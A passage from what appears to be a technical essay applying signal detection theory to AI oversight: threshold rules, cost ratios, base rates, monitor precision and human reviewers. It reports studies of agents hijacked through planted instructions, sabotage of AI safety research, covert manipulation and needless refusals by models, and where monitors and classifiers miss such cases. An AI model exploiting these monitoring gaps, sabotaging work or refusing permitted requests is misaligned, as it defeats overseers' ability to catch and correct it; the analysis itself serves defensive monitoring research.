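The HIV tests measured a continuous quantity, and each manufacturer chose its own cut-off. In data that Swets and colleagues later summarised, one test caught 95% of infections and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected samples. Another test, which was equally good at distinguishing infected from uninfected samples, caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. The two cut-offs probably wouldn't both suit the same clinics.

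Manufacturers had set the tests' thresholds for screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) points out that throwing away a good pint of blood does much less harm than alarming an uninfected person. The base rates differed even more than the costs. An estimated 30 in 100,000 low-risk blood donors were infected, compared with 45,000 in 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. With costs held constant, the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold is about 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors, but the tests used the same threshold for both.

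Kaivanto and Steel use a calculation for tuberculosis to show how much such a range matters. They take a 1971 estimate that a missed case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and assume a test with a d′ of 1. At a prevalence of 0.05%, as in the United States, the best threshold flags about 2% of healthy people and catches about one case in seven. With the same cost ratio but a prevalence of 0.87%, as in Lusaka province in Zambia in 2009, the best threshold flags 78% of healthy people and catches 96% of cases. They also note that when the condition is very rare, a finite change in the cost ratio can have almost no effect on the error rates.

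The aircraft case shows why inspectors need to consider base rates as well as the harm from each kind of error when they set a threshold. A missed crack in a wing can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm takes a plane out of service for a while, which is a reason to flag anything doubtful. But cracks are rare, and Swets and colleagues warn that a lenient threshold would ground an unworkable number of sound planes. An AI company whose agents rarely misbehave faces the same difficulty, since most of its monitor's alarms may be false even when the threshold is right.

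In practice, the inspectors had no common threshold. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, another way of imaging metal. Swets and colleagues plotted each technician's error rates, and the points covered almost the entire usable ROC space. Some technicians flagged hardly any uncracked specimens, while others flagged nearly all of them. The bases also differed greatly in how well their technicians told cracked metal from uncracked, so the Air Force could have improved both discrimination and thresholds.

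Hospitals vary similarly in how often they restrain patients. Scurich and John's *Constraints on Restraints* treats the use of straps and other mechanical restraints on psychiatric inpatients as a signal detection problem. It cites studies in which the share of patients restrained ranged from 1% to 51%, and reports that which hospital a patient is in predicts restraint more consistently than the patient's age or diagnosis. Some hospitals receive more violent patients, which may explain part of the difference. A false alarm can do serious harm, since rough estimates attribute 50 to 150 deaths a year to restraints.

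### Other rules for choosing a threshold

Evaluators of AI systems often set the threshold by a rule that doesn't include costs. The table shows how common rules of this kind perform for the overseer with a d′ of 2 when 1% of outputs are bad and when 0.1% are. Each cell gives the share of bad outputs caught, followed by the share of good outputs rejected.

| Rule | 1% of outputs bad | 0.1% of outputs bad |
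|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, cost ratio 100 | 84% / 16% | 44% / 1.6% |
| Highest accuracy | 10% / 0.05% | 0.7% / 0.0004% |
| Youden's index | 84% / 16% | 84% / 16% |
| False-rejection budget of 1% | 37% / 1% | 37% / 1% |
| Minimax, cost ratio 100 | 99.3% / 68% | 99.3% / 68% |

Maximising accuracy means minimising the total number of errors, which is the expected-cost rule with a cost ratio of 1. This suits the drafting assistant whose user rereads everything, but not a monitor for rare and dangerous actions, because that monitor would be most accurate if it let nearly all of them through.

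Youden's index, proposed in 1950, is soundness plus completeness minus 1. It is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, which is midway between the two bell curves if they have equal width. In the first column it gives almost the same answer as the cost rule, but only by coincidence. A slope of 1 is optimal when the cost ratio equals (1 − π)/π, which is 99 when 1% of outputs are bad and 999 when 0.1% are. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, likewise objects that the index implies a cost ratio that changes with the prevalence of the disease, and doubts that this ratio reflects what decision-makers want.

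*New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* cites the biostatistician Margaret Pepe's view that Youden's index is a reasonable summary when the two errors have costs of similar magnitude. If that means the cost of each error, the view is correct only when half of all cases are positive. If it means the total cost of errors among the sick and among the healthy, the view holds at any base rate, but someone has to know the base rate to compare the totals. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* recommends the index but still says that deciding which error matters more is a clinical question, not a statistical one. The index is a sensible way to describe a test before anyone knows where it will be used. Kudum and colleagues used it in roughly this way, to turn their monitor's continuous score into a simple warning for the reviewers.

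Designers of AI monitors usually fix a false-rejection budget, which is the share of good outputs the monitor may flag, and then catch as many bad outputs as possible within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule for this is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations for AI agents at a budget of 10% and gives two practical reasons for fixing the budget. A company can set the threshold from harmless traffic alone, without knowing how common misuse is, and it usually knows how many flagged cases its staff can review.

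Pramod and colleagues also require the first flag to arrive between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. A flag raised after the data has left the company counts as a failure, which makes sense because it comes too late to prevent the harm.

A budget is the right rule when review capacity is the limit. Each extra false alarm takes a few minutes to review up to that limit, but beyond it reviewers start missing or skipping cases, so no single value of C_FR works on both sides of the limit. However, a budget doesn't limit how many bad outputs get through. In the table, a 1% budget lets 63% of them pass, however much harm they do.

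One can also set the threshold by holding the false acceptance rate constant. Scurich and colleagues consider how the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) might choose which unvetted air passengers get quicker screening, where a false acceptance means sending a risky passenger through the quick line. If the agency held that rate at 1%, it would send about 90% of low-risk passengers to the normal line using a risk score with a d′ of 1, and 62% using a score with a d′ of 2. The agency picks passengers partly at random, giving those with better scores a higher chance, so that an attacker can't count on the quick line. With equal costs for the two errors and equal numbers of both kinds of passenger, moderate randomness nearly doubles the expected cost of errors at a d′ of 2, from 0.16 to 0.30 per passenger. Scurich and colleagues had no data on the agency's real scores, so these figures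 only illustrate the tradeoff.

Designers who know the costs but not the base rate can use the minimax rule, which chooses the threshold that minimizes the worst-case expected cost. At that threshold, C_FA times the false-acceptance rate equals C_FR times the false-rejection rate, so the expected cost is the same whatever share of outputs is bad. With a cost ratio of 100 and a d′ of 2, the overseer rejects 68% of good outputs, the same as under the expected-cost rule if 16% of outputs were bad. If only 1% are bad, minimax has more than twice the expected cost of the expected-cost rule. That may be acceptable when an opponent controls the base rate, for example by flooding a system with attacks.

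Net benefit differs from the other rules because it is a way of scoring an overseer at a given preference. It comes from decision curve analysis, which medical statisticians introduced in 2006. *Decision curve analysis* explains that it starts from a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. A person who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below, is treating one missed cancer as equal to nine needless biopsies. The score is then:

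net benefit = (true positives − false positives × odds at the threshold probability) / number of cases

For an overseer, the true positives are bad outputs rejected, the false positives are good outputs rejected, and the odds are C_FR/C_FA. With 100,000 outputs and a cost ratio of 100, the overseer in the first column catches 843 bad outputs and rejects about 15,800 good ones. Its net benefit equals that of catching 843 − 15,800/100 = 685 bad outputs with no false rejections. On the same scale, rejecting everything is equivalent to catching 10 bad outputs, and accepting everything is equivalent to catching none.

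For any given preference, the threshold with the highest net benefit is the one with the lowest expected cost. The method's advantage is that it compares whole systems. One study cited in *Decision curve analysis* compared two models that predict prostate cancer. The first had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was less well calibrated, so neither AUC nor calibration could settle which model a clinic should use. Net benefit accounts for both. It also shows when using an overseer is worse than having none.

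### If nobody knows the costs

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic's scale of harm from 0 to 10 ranks harmful actions, but it doesn't specify how many needlessly blocked actions are worth accepting to prevent one harmful action.

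People who decline to say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm arguably still act on a ratio, which can be calculated from their threshold, the base rate and the ROC curve. The more lenient of the two HIV tests operated where the slope of its curve was 0.40. For low-risk blood donors, that threshold makes sense only if a missed infection is about 8,300 times as bad as a false alarm. For visitors to methadone clinics, the implied ratio is about three, and it is unlikely that anyone believed both figures.

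The same calculation applies to AI monitors. A company that uses a monitor with a d′ of 2 and a false-alarm budget of 1% is acting as if a missed bad action were about 7 times as costly as a false alarm when 1% of actions are bad, and about 70 times as costly when 0.1% are. If its managers think the true cost ratio is in the thousands, the false-alarm budget is too small or the monitor is too weak.

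Kaivanto and Steel apply this method to the convention that a scientific result is significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For an experiment with a d′ of 2, the convention is optimal only if the odds against the hypothesis, multiplied by how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, equal 3.63. If only one hypothesis in eleven is true, a false negative would have to be nearly three times as bad as a false positive. They stress that this reconstructs the values that would justify a threshold, which may not be the values of the people who chose it, since convenience and habit also set thresholds. But the reconstruction can show whom a threshold harms. For example, tuberculosis is many times more common in some prisons than outside, and they argue that using the general population's threshold there can be read as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives.

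Another way to set the costs is to ask people. The tuberculosis ratio of 400 came from Lusted, who asked physicians to weigh correct and mistaken diagnoses. The considerations listed included the value to the patient and to society, but also the physician's self-esteem, reputation and fee, so it matters who is asked. Researchers studying the confinement of people who may be violent have asked those with authority over the outcome. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* asked 26 judges how high the risk would have to be before they ordered short-term commitment, and remarks that although everyone agreed the choice was a matter of policy, nobody had asked the policy makers. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* (1993) studied how people feel about each of the four possible outcomes, including the confinement of someone who would have harmed nobody. Scurich and colleagues call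 the acceptable tradeoff an inherently subjective value judgement. Someone has to make that judgement before signal detection theory can be used to work out what follows from it.

A third option is to report results over a range of values, since people may disagree or give only rough answers. The kidney study set out seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* fixes a range of threshold probabilities from 5% to 30%. A 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a 30% threshold treats it as about 2.3 times as bad. The model beat both referring everyone and referring no one over most of that range, so people who weigh the two errors quite differently could agree to use it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step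 guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes of decision curve plots "benefit" and "preference" to make them easier to read in this way.

AI evaluations can do something similar with less work. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tests monitors for AI agents that probe computer systems for security flaws and must stay within an agreed scope. A missed violation is the harm the monitor is meant to prevent, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human reviewer and adds to their fatigue. The study therefore recommends two settings, one that catches most violations with few false alarms and one that catches as many as possible before false alarms become too frequent. Human review is a third option between accepting and rejecting an action, and it makes a false alarm less harmful.

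A rough estimate of the cost ratio is often good enough. For the overseer with a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1% and a true cost ratio of 100, guessing 50 or 200 raises the expected cost by about 9%, while guessing 10 or 1,000 raises it by about 80%. It is therefore worth some effort to get the ratio right within a factor of two, but more precision achieves little. Errors in the ratio also matter less when the overseer discriminates better. With a d′ of 4, the same tenfold error adds about a seventh as much to the expected cost.

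### Who should weigh the costs

Philosophers of science have debated a version of this problem, called inductive risk, since the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because how much evidence they should require before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. They need more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Kaivanto and Steel accept this conclusion for the sake of argument, but object that its supporters rarely say how much evidence is enough. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate this, and the result sometimes contradicts the informal argument. Some philosophers have said that scientists should relax the conventional 5% significance threshold when false negatives are much worse than false positives. Kaivanto and Steel reply that even if false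 negatives are ten times worse, a threshold of 5% or stricter can still be right in a field where almost all the hypotheses tested are false.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act. This division of labour is useful in practice for AI overseers because a company can apply different costs to the same probability when an agent moves from a scratch file to a production database. It works only if the reported probability does not itself depend on the costs, and Kudum and colleagues found that it often does. They showed four AI reviewers the same patches twice, once with equal costs and once with a note that a false acceptance cost ten times as much, along with the matching threshold. The reported chance of failure should have stayed the same, but it moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average.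 Some of that was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the change was larger than the change from repeating a prompt.

The decisions got worse as well. Rejecting both patches for every issue would have cost 1 unit per issue, but the reviewers who knew about the high cost of false acceptances incurred between 1.4 and 3.7. Three of the four reported lower risks on average after learning about that cost. When Kudum and colleagues took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applied the ten-to-one rule in code, the cost fell to between 1.0 and 1.13. This was still no better than rejecting everything, because the reviewers couldn't tell good patches from bad ones well enough when false acceptances cost so much.

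## Why most alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare

A person who receives a flag from a monitor needs to know how likely the flagged output is to be bad. That figure is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are in fact bad. It follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the base rate, TPR (the true-positive rate, or soundness) is the share of bad outputs the monitor flags, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of good outputs it flags. The numerator is the rate of correct flags, and the denominator is the rate of all flags.

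### One monitor at three base rates

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through an example about impersonation in calls and messages. Their hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks and needlessly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. For 100,000 interactions, the results are:

| Base rate | Attacks | Attacks stopped | Legitimate interactions interrupted | Precision |
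|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If attacks become a hundred times rarer, the number of correct alarms also falls a hundredfold, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. At a base rate of 0.1%, there are about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped.

An alarm is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds of an attack by TPR/FPR, which is 90 here. But if the odds are 999 to 1 against an attack before the alarm, they are still about 11 to 1 against it afterwards.

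Catching more attacks would barely improve precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, stopping every attack instead of 90% of them would raise it from 8.3% to 9.1%. A defence that still stopped 90% of attacks but interrupted only 0.1% of legitimate interactions would have a precision of 47.4%.

The AUC is the same in all three rows because it compares one bad output with one good one, however rare bad outputs are. In use, the monitor checks many good outputs for each bad one. Under the equal-width bell-curve model, a monitor with these error rates has an AUC of about 0.995, so on average about 0.5% of good outputs look more suspicious than a given bad one. That is about half an output when there are 99 good outputs for every bad one, and about 50 outputs when there are 9,999.

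### The base-rate fallacy

People who ignore the base rate when they interpret an alarm commit the base-rate fallacy. The classic account for computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

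Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so an intrusion detector has to find 2 suspicious events among 100,000. If it catches both and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real even if it misses no intrusions.

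Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the main limit on an intrusion detection system, and doubts that operators would keep responding if even half the alarms were false. The evidence for this comes from power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet tested it in computer security. Axelsson also expects the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. AI agents that take more actions per incident would have the same effect.

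### Benchmarks contain too many bad outputs

Researchers usually test monitors on data with far more misbehaviour than they expect in use, because they need enough examples of it to measure the detection rate. Precision can therefore be much higher on the test data than in use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector of failed agent runs has a precision of at least 97% on a set in which 144 of 165 runs failed. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 87%. At the same error rates, the detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

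In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied how precision changes when language models look for "hidden intentions", meaning covert attempts to steer users. Their ten categories include undisclosed product promotion, emotional manipulation and false claims of consensus. They induced these behaviours in two small models using 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered the behaviour. They then asked other models to judge the answers, sometimes naming the category and sometimes asking only whether the answer was manipulative.

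Even with the category named, precision depended heavily on the base rate. When GPT-4.1 looked for needless refusals and moralising, it caught 99% of cases with a precision of 82% on the balanced set. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22%, and so a precision of about 19% if 5% of answers are bad. The judges generally did worse without the category. The table applies the precision formula to their average error rates in that setting:

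| Judge | Manipulative answers caught | Clean answers flagged | Precision at 50% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 94% | 46% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 88% | 28% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 81% | 18% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 60% | 7% | 1.5% |

Balanced tests can also rank judges in the wrong order for settings where misbehaviour is rare. Many studies rank detectors by F1, which combines precision and TPR. On the balanced set, Claude Opus 4 has a higher F1 than o3 (0.75 against 0.57), but at a base rate of 1% its F1 would be about 0.03 and o3's about 0.22. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar reversal for detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, a single detector has a precision of 57% and an ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

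Srivastav and colleagues argue that more capable models do not close the gap, but the newest judge they tested was GPT-5.4, and much stronger models now exist. A better judge could lower the false-positive rate enough to change these figures. But the manipulation in their tests was overt and confined to single answers, and subtler manipulation would probably be harder to catch.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict misconduct from the steps that lead up to it. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, adjusts the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which staff. Each step looks legitimate, but together they set up favouritism towards candidates tied to particular staff. The benchmark has 1,000 sequences, some ethical and some unethical, and a monitor sees only the steps before anything openly unethical happens.

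The study reports precision at a base rate of 8% and calls a monitor informative if its precision is at least 70% and it misses at most 25% of unethical sequences. None of the tested models met both thresholds. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31%. Qwen3-30B-A3B with its reasoning mode off came closest, missing 27% with a precision of 89%.

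The 8% is a rough estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious, and the study states that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave. If misbehaviour is rarer, precision falls even for the good results. Qwen3-30B-A3B's figures imply a precision of about 49% at a base rate of 1% and 9% at 0.1%.

### Which good outputs the monitor sees

Attackers can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the web pages or emails it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise anomalous agents. In test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were bad, and no evaluation varied that share.

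One of several detectors tested on synthetic records of agent sessions was a simple statistical model that used the agent's choice of tools and general behaviour. It had an AUC of 0.879. At the threshold chosen in training, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its alerts would be true, which is about 12 false alerts for every true one.

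Precision depended as much on the kind of harmless session as on the base rate. The model flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", a separate group of harmless sessions that are harder to tell from attacks. With the attack rate held at 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also describes the harmless sessions used to calculate it.

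Because precision also depends on the threshold, Abbasi and colleagues report a summary called prevalence-weighted average precision. They lower the threshold in steps and use the formula to calculate precision at each one for a chosen base rate. They then average the results, weighting each step by the share of bad outputs it newly catches. At a base rate of 2%, the simple model scores 0.23, a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls scores 0.38, and random guessing scores about 0.02. The two detectors' AUCs are much closer, at 0.88 and 0.94.

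The calculation uses every hijacked session in the test set, whatever the base rate. In an earlier version of the study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded hijacked sessions until they made up only 2% of the set, which made the simple model's confidence interval about two and a half times as wide.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark, it had an AUC of 0.93 with an open Llama model, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision rose to 32% on those runs but was only 5.4% on the synthetic sessions. So even a company that knew its attack rate exactly would need to test the monitor on its own traffic.

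### A verifier that doubts most true statements

The contrast between test and use is greatest for Euston, a small model that judges whether mathematical statements are true. Language models tend to "prove" false statements when asked, so Cheng, Dai and Sun (*Euston*, 2026) trained Euston on statements from research papers paired with subtly corrupted versions. On a test set of 200 true and 200 false statements, it called 79% of the false ones false, but also 51.5% of the true ones.

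About 60% of Euston's "false" verdicts on that set were correct. Cheng and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of statements were false, about 1.5% of those verdicts would be correct. If 100 of 10,000 statements were false, Euston would flag about 5,180 statements, and 79 of those flags would be correct.

The official benchmark for this task contains only false statements, so every "false" verdict on it is correct. Euston scored 87% when asked to disprove the statements, up from 40% before training. Cheng and colleagues don't take this gain at face value, because a model could also improve by simply saying "false" more often.

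### What a weak flag can still justify

If precision is low, a flag is poor grounds for punishing someone or blocking their work, but it may still be a good reason to look again. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when intruders are rare, but that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

Under the expected-cost rule from the previous section, a response is worthwhile if the output is likely enough to be bad. For flagged outputs as a group, that likelihood is the precision. If R is the harm that the response prevents when the output is bad, divided by what it costs when the output is good, then:

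break-even precision = 1 / (1 + R)

R depends on the response as well as the harm. The ratios below are illustrative, and the last column applies them to the monitor that catches 90% of bad outputs and flags 1% of good ones.

| Response to a flag | R | Break-even precision | Lowest base rate at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the user's account | 1 | 50% | 1.1% |
| Stop the agent's session | 10 | 9.1% | 0.11% |
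| Block the action and let the agent try another way | 100 | 1.0% | 0.011% |
| Have another model look at it | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0011% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, 8.3% of the monitor's alarms are correct. This precision is too low to justify closing accounts or stopping sessions, but high enough to justify blocking single actions or reviewing flagged outputs. A review that recognises only half of the bad outputs prevents half as much harm as one that recognises them all, which halves R.

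If precision is above the break-even point, responding to every flag is better than responding to none. The threshold may still be wrong, because outputs that only just reach it are less likely to be bad than the average flagged output. The overseer in the previous section, with a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 100, has a precision of about 5% at its best threshold, so about 95% of its alarms are false. Any stricter threshold would increase the expected loss.

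A flag is useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose 1% of the statements in a collection are false. A statement that Euston flags then has a 1.5% chance of being false, and one it doesn't flag has about a 0.4% chance. Euston's verdict changes what a reader should check only if R is between about 65 and 230. Below that range, the reader shouldn't check any statements, and above it, the reader should check all of them. For the monitor with rates of 90% and 1%, the range at the same base rate is about 1 to 980.

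A false alarm also does more harm when it interrupts more work. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe for detecting leaks in an agent's individual calls. About 24% of the calls it flags are real leaks, which could well justify reviewing each one. But at a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes contain at least one flag, so halting every flagged episode would stop most of the work.

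Anthropic designed Claude Code's action classifier with false alarms in mind. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If every block ended the session and errors were independent, an agent taking 500 harmless checked actions would have about an 87% chance of losing its session to a false alarm. Instead, the system stops the agent and calls in the user only after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total.

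The number of blocks alone is weak evidence that the blocks were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous.

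### Checking only the risky actions

One remedy is to raise the base rate of misbehaviour among the actions that the monitor checks. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them bad, and 90 of the bad ones are among the riskiest 50,000. Suppose also that the monitor flags 90% of bad actions and 1% of the others. If it checks everything, it catches 90 bad actions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.9%. If it checks only the riskiest 50,000, it catches 81 and raises about 500 false alarms, for a precision of 14%. Ten bad actions then go unchecked, nine of which the monitor would have caught.

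The real improvement may be smaller. Harmless actions in a risky category, such as deleting files the user wanted gone, may look more like misbehaviour than ordinary actions do, as Abbasi and colleagues found with hard negatives. If the monitor wrongly flagged 3% of these harmless actions instead of 1%, its precision would be about 5%, still several times higher than when it checks everything.

Claude Code's classifier doesn't check edits inside the project or actions that only read or search files. It checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Exemptions become dangerous if they cover the actions most likely to do harm. In June 2026, 5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python command. Claude Code suspends such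 rules in auto mode because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier.

Ho and colleagues likewise recommend concentrating checks for impersonation on valuable requests. A company that calls back before every large transfer can tolerate more false alarms than one that blocks routine calls. Automated checks can also filter flags before anyone acts on them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before a human response.

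### Reporting precision over a range

Evaluators rarely know the base rate in deployment, and estimating it is a separate problem. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, with separate figures for each kind of request if their base rates differ. They also warn against measuring the false-positive rate on deliberately difficult harmless cases if ordinary traffic is easier. Abbasi and colleagues suggest reporting precision at attack rates such as 1% to 10%, and the false-positive rate separately for each kind of harmless session.

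Even a detector with no false positives in testing needs a range for its precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks. One of Abbasi and colleagues' text classifiers flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. Its precision could therefore be as low as 77% if 2% of sessions are attacks, and as low as 16% if 0.1% are.

Half of a monitor's flags are correct when the base rate is FPR/(TPR + FPR). That rate is about 39% for Euston, 20% for the simple hijacking detector and 6% for the neural network that reads tool calls. It is about 0.5% for Claude Code's classifier, although the 83% detection rate used to calculate it comes from only 52 real dangerous actions. The classifier's precision would be about 68% if 1% of the actions it checked were dangerous, 17% if 0.1% were, and 2% if 0.01% were.

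## Human reviewers as detectors

A person who reviews an AI system's outputs is also a detector, with a threshold and a limited ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

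### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study what makes human oversight effective. They describe a reviewer by sensitivity (d′), which is how well the reviewer can detect errors, and response bias (the criterion), which is how readily the reviewer reports an error given the evidence they perceive. In medicine, "sensitivity" instead means soundness, which changes whenever the threshold moves.

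The two quantities are changed by different remedies. A reviewer who approves faulty code because they can't follow it needs training, or a display that shows what the code changed. One who notices the fault but hesitates to report it needs different instructions or incentives, such as no penalty from their manager for false alarms. Telling the first reviewer to be stricter would mostly make them reject more good code.

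The division isn't exact. Training can change how common a reviewer expects errors to be, which moves the threshold. A reward for finding errors can make people look harder, which gives them more evidence. But the division fits some findings from airport security. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that screeners need initial and repeated training to detect prohibited items well, partly because many objects look very different in an X-ray image.

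Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Otherwise, two equally perceptive reviewers may disagree because they hold different standards.

Measuring either quantity requires testing reviewers on outputs with known faults. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests with real reviewers, which are expensive. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer attended a course, but it can't measure how many errors they catch.

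Human reviewers have done poorly in tests with planted errors or sabotage. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones at one threshold. Their overall AUROC was 0.59, which was not significantly better than chance.

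*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some idea of why reviewers miss errors. Its 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A lower threshold for flagging errors wouldn't have helped much, because these reviewers had little evidence to act on.

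### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which participants looked for a target among other objects and could take as long as they liked. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

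Experts are susceptible to it too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which kept cancer rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session. The first two rows below give the published error rates, and the others apply the earlier formulas to them.

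| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible. The radiologists' threshold was clearly higher in the clinic, since the gap in c, which measures threshold, is almost three times its standard error if the readings were independent. The gap in d′, which measures sensitivity, is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The two settings also differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they believed they were reading real patients' scans.

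Much more evidence supports the view that the threshold is what changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 1–30% of trials had a target with one in which 40–60% did. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These are standard deviations of the participants' criteria, not of their suspicion scores. The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, which suggests some publication bias, so the true average may be lower than 1.80.

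One leading account is that people change two thresholds. They require more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner when they haven't found one. A code reviewer who stopped sooner would read fewer files before approving the change. Attention may also play a part, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

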